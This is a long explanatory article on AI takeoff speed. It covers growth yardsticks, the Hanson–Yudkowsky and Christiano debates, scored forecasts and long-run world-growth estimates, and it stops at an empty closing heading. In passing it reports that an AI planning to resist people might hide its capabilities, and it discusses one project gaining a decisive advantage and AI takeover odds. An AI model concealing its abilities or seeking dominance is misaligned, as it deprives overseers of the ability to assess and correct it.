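# AI takeoff speed and whether one project could outgrow the world economy

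## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the economy. People disagree about whether it would be abrupt or gradual, with years of visible and growing effects. They also disagree about whether a single company, government or closed alliance could use its AI to outgrow everyone else, perhaps as far as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Both questions were speculative for decades. They became more pressing in November 2026, when the research group METR estimated that AI development at the company Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models themselves. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.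 Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

Discussions of takeoff often mix up four questions: when advanced AI arrives, how long the change takes once it has begun, whether it comes in a jump, and how concentrated the gains are. Forecasters call the first "timelines". METR's *Simpler AI timelines model* (2026), for example, estimates when AI could take over coding or AI research, but not how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. A forecast also needs to specify which event it dates, because the candidates could be years apart. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several that people confuse, including the moment when AI takes over AI research, the first large effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

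A takeoff's length and its abruptness are separate measures, because a process can be quick without containing any jumps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on its face is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it. A takeoff can also contain a jump and still be slow. A single discovery might lift AI from clumsy to expert within a week, but hospitals, ministries and building firms might take twenty years to reorganize around it. Whether a change looks like a jump also depends on what one plots. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 earns a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200 overturns society, even though the rate of growth is the same.

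The terms "slow" and "fast" obscure this distinction, so *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, because useful AI tools contribute to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp one they contribute little until near the end.

Takeoff speed is also separate from concentration, which is how much of the gains and control goes to a single firm. If five firms reached the same breakthrough within weeks of one another and rented it to anyone who paid, world output might double in a year while the gains went to millions of customers and no firm was in command. A gradual takeoff could also have a dominant leader, if one firm stayed a year ahead of its rivals through a fifteen-year expansion and took most of the profit at every stage. But speed and concentration are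 related. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) points out that when AI improves faster, a rival a few months behind is further behind in ability, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### Three yardsticks

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected a gradual transition because cruder versions of a technology usually come first and are already useful. He proposed a test of takeoff speed based on gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. By this test, which Kokotajlo quotes in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling begins before any such four-year doubling has finished. People now commonly use "slow takeoff" and "fast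 takeoff" in this sense.

A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* every year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3 percent a year, it doubles in about 23 years; at 30 percent, in a little over two and a half. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which corresponds to annual growth of 2.8 percent. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

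If annual growth climbs through 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent and only later reaches 100, the takeoff is slow, because output multiplies by 2.4 over those four years. If growth runs at 3, 3, 5 and 10 percent and then jumps to 100, the takeoff is fast, because output rises by only 23 percent over the four earlier years. Even in the slow case, the economy grows many times faster than it does today. If world output never doubles within a single year, the test classifies the takeoff as neither slow nor fast.

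In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom measures takeoff speed in calendar time. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, he calls the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano uses these terms differently. A two-year transition is moderate for Bostrom but could be slow or fast for Christiano, depending on what output did in the meantime. Bostrom's scale also requires a point at which AI becomes "human-level", which is hard to identify if systems far surpass people at some tasks while still failing at others.

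Most recent forecasting uses a third measure, the time between two capability milestones. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 percent. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the switch and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people now doing the work. Davidson concedes that 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. He rejected 5 percent because a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for it, and 50 percent because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. He deliberately starts measuring earlier than Bostrom does because he thinks the larger disagreement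 is about the run-up to human-level AI.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, measures takeoff by milestones inside AI companies. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff. A 2026 update redefined this milestone as the point at which the leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete as well. The last is superintelligence, which requires an AI to beat the top human experts by twice as much as those experts beat a typical professional, in nearly every kind of mental work. In December 2025, the group's Eli Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it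 would take less than three. These milestones are close to what safety researchers worry about, but they are harder to observe than economic output, and the group describes its translation from skill at AI research into general ability as very rough.

### When the yardsticks disagree

A takeoff can be fast by capability milestones and slow by Christiano's test. A laboratory might go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in ten months, but factories, power lines and clinical trials would still take time, customers would need to reorganize, and regulators could keep capable systems out of use. Davidson doesn't define takeoff by growth rates because capabilities might explode while bottlenecks delay the effect on output or keep it small. If economic growth in the following years then ran at 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test even though the capability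 transition took less than a year.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* is based on the premise that AI accounts for a tiny part of the economy until late in its development, so steady technical progress may hardly register in world output until shortly before AI dominates it. A reply in the discussion of that essay gives a numerical example in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then grows from two times human output to four times over the next year. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1 percent of human output. AI alone therefore nearly doubles the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so this narrowly counts as a slow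 takeoff.

If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is about an eighth of human output. The economy has grown by perhaps a quarter over the preceding four years, so the takeoff is fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout. This result depends most on the assumption that AI and people are perfect substitutes. If they produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, AI raises total output earlier and the result moves toward a slow takeoff.

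Christiano's test is therefore best for judging how much economic warning the world would get, but it doesn't work well for dating developments inside a laboratory.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant, and superexponential when the growth rate keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme form of superexponential growth that economists' models most often produce. Its doubling times shrink so quickly that the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held forever.

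Ord retells a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the research that makes computers faster. Each time computers double in speed, the digital researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, and the total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow. The table compares this path with exponential growth and with a path in between, on which doubling times shrink more gradually.

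| Size relative to the start | Exponential (each doubling takes 2 years) | Superexponential, no end date (2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … years) | Hyperbolic (2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 times | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 times | 6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 8 | 4.2 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 times | 20 | 5.9 | 3.996 |
| About 1 million times | 40 | 7.2 | just under 4 |

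The second and third paths are identical after two doublings and differ by about two months after three, so they would be hard to distinguish using early data.

A standard equation in such models is d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *A* is the growing quantity, *k* is a constant and *p* measures how strongly the present level feeds further growth. If *p* equals 1, doubling *A* doubles the amount added each year, and growth is exponential. If *p* is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *p* is above 1, even at 1.01, growth is hyperbolic. In Solomonoff's example, *p* is 2. This sharp threshold comes partly from the form of the equation. Ord shows that under other equations, such as one in which the yearly gain is proportional to *A* log *A*, growth outruns every exponential but stays finite at every date, like the middle path in the table.

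Using a hyperbolic model doesn't require believing that the quantity will reach infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. A population of bacteria grows exponentially until it runs short of food, and hyperbolic growth would likewise end once some limit took hold. The practical question is how far the quantity rises before then. A model that holds for only four years can still cover a thousandfold increase.

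### Good's argument and the inputs to AI progress

The idea that AI might follow such a curve goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

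Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* reprints that closing proviso, which many retellings omit. The argument describes a feedback loop now usually called recursive self-improvement, a term Ord applies to any use of AI to build better AI, even when humans still do almost all the work. The argument does not establish how fast the loop runs. Bostrom models the rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the system smarter. Better AI increases the effort, but if the remaining problems become harder in the same proportion, improvement does not accelerate.

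That effort acts on a small set of inputs. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic a developer's chips can perform. Developers use it to train new models, run experiments that test research ideas, and run finished models, so the chips that trained a system can later run many copies of it. Algorithms are the methods that determine how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Training has two main stages. First, the developer adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts a vast body of text and other data well. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

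Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, put yearly rates on these inputs. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, and investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to roughly a third each year, and one estimate for modern models is nearer a sixth. The three factors multiply:

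1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The product is the annual growth in effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were additional hardware. The report rounds this growth down to tenfold a year, which means effective compute doubles about every three and a half months.

AI labor affects these inputs in different ways. More chips require factories, electricity and money. Better algorithms require researchers and compute for experiments, but developers can use them on chips already in place, so the feedback loop could be fastest for algorithms. Data may be a constraint because high-quality human text is finite. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome this by training models on data the models generate by interacting with simulated and real environments. They consider using AI to produce training data for its successors an early form of recursive self-improvement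 that is plausibly under way.

Effective compute is still an input, so its growth alone doesn't show how fast ability is growing. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth each year brings one step a year, with no acceleration. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues hold that nobody can yet say definitively which relation will apply.

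## The debates between Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts. One point of dispute was how much ability each further round of improvement would bring. The posts are collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Both agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about whether a single AI, written by hand, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

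### The 2008 exchange

Yudkowsky's argument starts with optimization processes, which he defines as anything that reliably hits small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Natural selection does this when it produces a cat, and an engineer does it when she designs a car. In both cases, Yudkowsky argues, the process stays almost fixed while its products improve. Animals become more elaborate, but they don't redesign natural selection, apart from rare exceptions such as the origin of sex. Scientists build on earlier science, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own design would end this separation, because each improvement would also make it better at improving itself. Yudkowsky thought that an AI below some level of skill could no more do this than a chimpanzee could rewrite its own brain, but he expected an AI above that level to improve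 rapidly, over weeks or hours rather than years.

Yudkowsky's argument also required the distance from weak to powerful AI to be short. One reason he gave was that progress depends on rare, deep insights. He guessed that about ten of them, perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human-level systems. Another reason was the short evolutionary step between chimpanzees and humans. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms rather than greater size.

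Yudkowsky also used evolution to answer the objection that each improvement might be exponentially harder than the last. He argued that selection pressure on human ancestors was roughly constant, yet later gains in intelligence did not take exponentially longer to appear. This is some evidence that improvements were plentiful on the way to human intelligence, but it doesn't show how many remain beyond that level or how many experiments an AI would need to find them.

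Hanson replied that a system able to change its own design may not know which changes would help. He also tested Yudkowsky's account against history. If changes to the search process matter most, the greatest accelerations should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, and the next greatest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson thought perhaps two of five dramatic events in the fossil record fitted this pattern. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, so Hanson guessed that networks of specialists mattered more.

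Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks, and that farming mattered to his account because it multiplied the number of human minds at work. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change at this level to cause an acceleration if past ones had not. This objection leaves Yudkowsky's forecast without a historical case to support it, but doesn't refute it. Writing and science left the brain unchanged, so their effects are weak evidence about the effects of redesigning it.

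Hanson based his own expectation on how innovation usually works. He thought that insights follow something like a power law, with many small ones and very few large ones. His main example was the inventor Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of makers and users. He used the same example to argue against the idea that one firm could improve its tools in private until it dominated the economy.

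Hanson also thought that useful ability consists mostly of accumulated content (facts, skills and habits) rather than a clever basic design. He argued that if people with somewhat better brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it has already learned. On this view, humans surpassed chimpanzees because language let them accumulate culture. Yudkowsky replied that other animals also had millions of years to accumulate content, but made little progress because their brains lacked the right design.

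Both can be right about that history, in which case their disagreement is about how fast an AI could absorb what people already know. Humanity took millennia to accumulate its knowledge, but an AI that could learn from the whole written record in a few months would not have to repeat the process. Hanson's premise about content would then no longer imply a slow transition.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

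In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the problem as one of returns on investment. He asked how much additional thinking power a mind gains by working to improve minds, and how much more it gains by reinvesting that power. He looked for evidence in the growth of hominid brains, the effects of faster hardware and larger populations, and the amount of natural selection it took to produce humans.

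Astral Codex Ten quotes a thought experiment from this work about Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky asks whether such minds would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. If thinking were the only input, they would need about 47 seconds. In practice, fabrication and testing would take up nearly all the time, so the example shows that the old rate would probably not continue, but it doesn't establish what the new rate would be.

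There is also evidence of falling returns. In many sciences, discoveries arrive at a constant rate even though the number of researchers grows exponentially, which suggests that researchers make the easier discoveries first. A smarter researcher therefore works faster but leaves harder problems for the next round of research.

Bostrom's ratio of effort to recalcitrance captures this balance. In symbols:

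d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort, which he calls optimization power, and *R* is recalcitrance. At first, human developers supply most of *O*. Bostrom calls the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of it the crossover. Well beyond that point, *O* grows roughly in proportion to *I*, and the outcome depends on *R*:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence doubles | Rate of improvement | Resulting growth |
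|---|---|---|
| Halves | Proportional to *I*² | Hyperbolic |
| Stays the same | Proportional to *I* | Exponential |
| Doubles | Constant | Linear |
| Quadruples | Proportional to 1/*I* | Slower and slower |

Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance near human level. For example, developers could buy more hardware for a system that had proved useful, and the system could read what people had already written. But neither he nor Yudkowsky had measurements that could distinguish these rows, and there is no agreed unit for measuring intelligence.

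### Christiano's continuity argument

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues for gradual change without relying on the exact returns. The argument rests on his point that cruder but useful versions usually come first. An AI slightly worse than an extremely capable one will still be very valuable, so companies competing for profit will build and use it. By the time the extremely capable system arrives, its predecessors will already have changed the economy. He therefore expected a slow takeoff by his output test, but gave about a one-third chance to a fast one.

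The argument depends on people trying hard to find the intermediate versions. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as an example of a jump. Christiano replied that too few people had worked on Go to fill in the steps before AlphaGo, and that he expected far fewer such jumps once investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano questioned whether the AlphaGo jump had been as large as Yudkowsky believed.

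Christiano applied the same reasoning to chimpanzees. Evolution did not select them for designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap from almost nothing to millions once it does. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for usefulness and would take an easy improvement as soon as they found it.

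In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay, and then he and Christiano discussed it directly. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains were general enough for nuclear engineering. He accepted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but he saw no reason to think that a system with most of the depth and breadth of human intelligence would arrive well before one with all of it.

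Christiano's reply greatly weakens the chimpanzee argument, because qualities that developers deliberately optimize should improve more steadily than a by-product of evolution. The argument still has some force for abilities that arise as a by-product of optimizing something else. For example, a company that trains its models to predict text or pass tests could see a sudden change in some broader ability that it was not measuring.

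### Thresholds and chain reactions

Yudkowsky also argued that some technologies have no useful weaker version. He said that the Wright brothers' aircraft was the first that could fly at all, and that no slightly worse bomb preceded the first nuclear one. He thought self-improvement might also have a threshold, where some systems would make a few improvements to themselves and run out of ideas, while slightly better ones would keep going.

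Christiano's answer was that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't behave so smoothly, and compared the case to a nuclear chain reaction, where a multiplication factor of 0.999 has very different results from one of 1.001. A simple calculation shows what the comparison implies. Suppose the first round of research produces a gain of 1, and each later round produces *k* times the gain of the round before:

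| *k* | Total gain after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 105 | 1,717 | about 22 million |

Yudkowsky is right that pushing *k* above 1 eventually makes an enormous difference, but the second and third rows are still close after 100 rounds. In a nuclear bomb, a round lasts about ten billionths of a second, so 10,000 rounds take about a ten-thousandth of a second. If a round of AI research takes a month, 100 rounds take more than eight years. Crossing the threshold would produce an abrupt takeoff only if rounds were very short or *k* rose well above 1 soon afterward. Yudkowsky did expect a short interval between mediocre and great self-improvement, perhaps a month or possibly an hour.

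Astral Codex Ten argues that this is implausible because AI can help with research long before it can do all of it, just as an intern may do much of a laboratory's work and still need a professor for the hardest problems. As AI takes over more tasks, each breakthrough requires less human labor, and the final step from very little human labor to none need not change much. Yudkowsky's view requires a long period in which better AI hardly helps, followed by a sudden change, and according to the essay there is no specific evidence for this pattern.

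Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about which measures of AI progress should be smooth. Early language models improved steadily on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but nobody could tell from the score when a model would become useful or dangerous. Yudkowsky complained that gradualists see smooth progress on a technical measure and then expect real-world abilities to improve smoothly too. Christiano offered to make gradualist predictions about revenue, jobs or any other measure Yudkowsky chose.

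Yudkowsky had other reasons to distrust economic measures. Regulators might keep useful systems out of the economy until more powerful ones arrived, and an AI that planned to resist people might hide how capable it was. Either could happen without a jump in the underlying technology, so Christiano could be right about technical progress and still be wrong about how much warning people would get from the economy.

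### Reference classes and the weak inside view

These arguments reflect a disagreement about how to forecast something that has never happened. In his published debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky distinguished three situations. Engineers could plot the path of the first Moon rocket before launch because they understood each part precisely. For a familiar kind of project, such as renovating a kitchen, the results of similar projects are usually a better guide than a detailed plan, which tends to be too optimistic. Forecasters call relying on those results the outside view. When the causes are new, Yudkowsky recommended a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about the causes but drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided.

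His example was again Moore's law. In 2008, he had no objection to extending the trend to 2015, but he did object to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, because human engineers had produced the trend and would no longer be setting its pace.

Hanson denied that comparing AI with past events meant relying on surface resemblance, because the features to compare depend on the question. A hammer's weight and volume matter if it will be carried in a tool kit, while its color and texture matter if it will decorate a wall. For questions about growth, he preferred concepts that economists had tested for decades on many kinds of innovation to ones Yudkowsky had worked out for himself. By those concepts, he thought, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar enough to be informative about AI. Yudkowsky thought that putting AI in this group nearly assumed the conclusion.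 Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the past pattern would not continue.

The outside view leaves forecasters much freedom in choosing which cases to compare. Astral Codex Ten calls the resulting exchange "reference class tennis", in which Yudkowsky offers nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, and Christiano offers ships, computers and chess engines. The weakness of reasoning from causes is that people can easily invent a causal story that fits events they already know about. Yudkowsky held that his understanding of intelligence could support a claim such as "things should speed up here" but not a claim that a doubling time would halve. He went beyond this rule when he forecast a takeoff of weeks or hours, because that is a claim about size as well as direction.

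An outside view of an unprecedented event is reasonable when the causes behind the earlier cases will still be at work. It suits the adoption of AI by hospitals or electricity companies, for example, where the same institutions and construction times will apply for at least some of the transition. A weak inside view is more reasonable when a known cause is about to change, as when AI replaces the researchers whose speed set an earlier trend. Forecasters can then use it to judge which way the trend should change, but they need measurements of the new process to estimate by how much, and there were none in 2008.

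### How the predictions fared

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions included few dates or numbers, so scoring those predictions requires interpretation. The table compares some of their clearer statements from 2008 to 2013 with later events.

| Subject | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route to human-like AI | Probably computer emulation of scanned human brains | Probably software designed by people | Machine learning advanced far ahead of brain emulation |
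| Cyc, a hand-built database of everyday facts | A promising approach | Hardly any real knowledge of the world | Language models overtook Cyc without needing its database |
| Computing power | AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets old methods run harder | A 2008 desktop could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's | The leading systems used vastly more computing power |
| Human knowledge | Essential | A good enough design could bypass much of it | AlphaGo Zero mastered Go within days without studying human games, but language models learn from huge amounts of human text |
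| Insights needed | Thousands, mostly small | About ten, or even fewer | A few influential ideas and a great deal of engineering |

Yudkowsky did better on the first two subjects and Hanson on the third. The last two are still arguable. Hanson also did better on whether rival developers would come to share designs, which affects how far one project could pull ahead.

The result on computing power matters most for takeoff speed. An AI that needs large amounts of hardware can't go from subhuman to superhuman overnight on a computer in somebody's basement. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* anticipated another problem, that an AI would gain only a limited amount by rewriting its code. The reader expected a working AI to have fairly little code, which people would already have optimized well, and the mind itself to consist mostly of learned connections. This describes current systems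 well, which is why discussions of self-improvement now focus on AI finding better ways to train its successors.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made forecasts on a question with a clearer answer, which was whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high-school students. Christiano put the chance at no more than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or higher. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

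Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore the better one. Someone who had considered the two men equally reliable should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one because of this result, which is a modest change. The bet tested how fast AI would progress rather than how smoothly. A year before the gold medals, Google DeepMind's systems had scored at the silver level, one point short of gold. They were the kind of slightly weaker predecessor that Christiano argued would come first.

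### Where they stand now

Christiano now expects much faster progress than he once did. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on November 16, Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him saying that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". He changed his estimate because of AI's recent performance on research in mathematics and computer science, and because METR reported faster progress at Anthropic.

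In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), the board member argued that the AI-driven advances in mathematics of October 2026 exceeded those of the previous decade, and connected this to takeoff by asking what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but AI companies are also investing much more in automating it.

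These are personal judgments, and some evidence points the other way. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. In a lecture published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He added that no quantitative model or reference class could supply such a number.

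Christiano still describes a gradual process in which AI takes over the work of AI research, but his new timing fits poorly with the slow takeoff he predicted in 2018. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output began a one-year doubling soon afterward, there would have been almost no time to complete a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would be fast by his own test. It could still be slow if construction, regulation or other delays held growth back for several years.

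Yudkowsky has put more emphasis on control than on speed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. Their argument doesn't require a takeoff lasting hours or weeks. In his 2023 essay *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson still considered it unlikely that a self-improving system would leap far ahead of all others, because that would require an unusually large and general innovation. Based on the historical record of world growth, he has long expected a dramatic acceleration, but one that spreads through the whole economy.

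## What the long record of world growth suggests

Hanson's expectation is based on estimates of world output that go back two million years. The earliest doublings of output probably took thousands of years or more, while output doubled between 2000 and 2019 alone. Hanson reads this history as a few long eras of steady growth, separated by jumps in the growth rate. Other researchers see one continuous acceleration, in which a larger economy grows faster because it is larger. If extended forward, both readings lead to growth far faster than today's within this century. Both also depend on estimates of output for periods when nobody recorded it.

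### Where the numbers come from

Researchers estimate early world output by multiplying population by average income. Most take population from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) says that the atlas's figures after 200 BC rest mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and its earlier figures on archaeology and anthropology. For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer uses Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates. Deevey's figure for 300,000 BC is one million people, based on 0.012 people per square kilometer across 85 million square kilometers of inhabited land.

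Estimates of income are even rougher. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) assumes that people in 10,000 BC lived on $400 a year in 1990 prices, which is roughly subsistence. At that income, the four million people then alive produced $1.6 billion a year. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) instead infers early incomes from population growth, based on the finding that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. By this method, average income rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, but the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly.

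The population figures in one historical database have a stated uncertainty of plus or minus 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's figures before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries. Most published series agree closely, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because their compilers often copied or adjusted earlier figures. De Long himself warns that the agreement doesn't make them correct.

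Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the early output series are essentially population series multiplied by a nearly constant income. A model's fit to output and another model's fit to population are therefore not independent evidence.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which Hanson first wrote in 1998 and revised in 2000, fits a small number of exponential curves to this record. Hanson started from De Long's output series but replaced the oldest population figures, using about 10,000 people for two million BC and half a million for 750,000 BC. The second replacement may have made the data worse, because Roodman found that the area and population density behind it multiply to 9.65 million people, almost twenty times the published figure.

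Hanson's basic idea is that a new way of living starts out as a tiny part of the economy but grows at its own, faster rate. Total growth hardly changes until the new part is large, and then speeds up to match it. When Hanson simply added such curves together, he needed four of them, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that matched no obvious era. He preferred to combine an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* with a formula that lets the changeover be sudden or gradual:

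(*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

The changeover is sharp when *a* is large, as when farmers and hunters compete for the same land, and gradual when *a* is small, as when industry and farming make each other more productive. The best fit needed only three modes, with an *a* of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

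| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings during the mode | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 9.2 by 2000 | About 140 times |

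Hanson assumed that the next mode would grow faster than industry by one of the factors in the last column. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next mode would begin, he assumed that industry would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode. The hunting and farming modes gave 1996 and 1976, which had already passed, while the brain mode gave 2072. Another way of counting doublings gave dates from 2067 to 2120. He concluded that the change would probably come within a century, although in the abstract of his final version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" this.

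Hanson also sketched what such a transition might look like. In the first year that anyone noticed it, the growth rate would be only 6 percent higher than before, rising, for example, from 4 percent to about 4.2 percent. Within six years, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

The forecast of a doubling time in weeks depends heavily on the choice of formula. With the four added curves, the same reasoning gives a next doubling time between about 18 days and four years. At the slow end of that range, the takeoff would count as neither slow nor fast by Christiano's test.

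Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-curve version implied that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and his preferred version implied 22-fold. Output in his data grew 37-fold, but the data included a large upward adjustment that De Long made for new kinds of goods and described as somewhat arbitrary. Without that adjustment, De Long's series grew about 19-fold.

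Growth since 2000 is a better test of the preferred model, which has done badly on it. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 percent a year. The old and new modes should have counted equally at the changeover in 2020, which implies world growth of nearly 6 percent. Actual growth has been about half that, and De Long's adjustment would add only about 0.7 percentage points a year.

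### More people, more ideas

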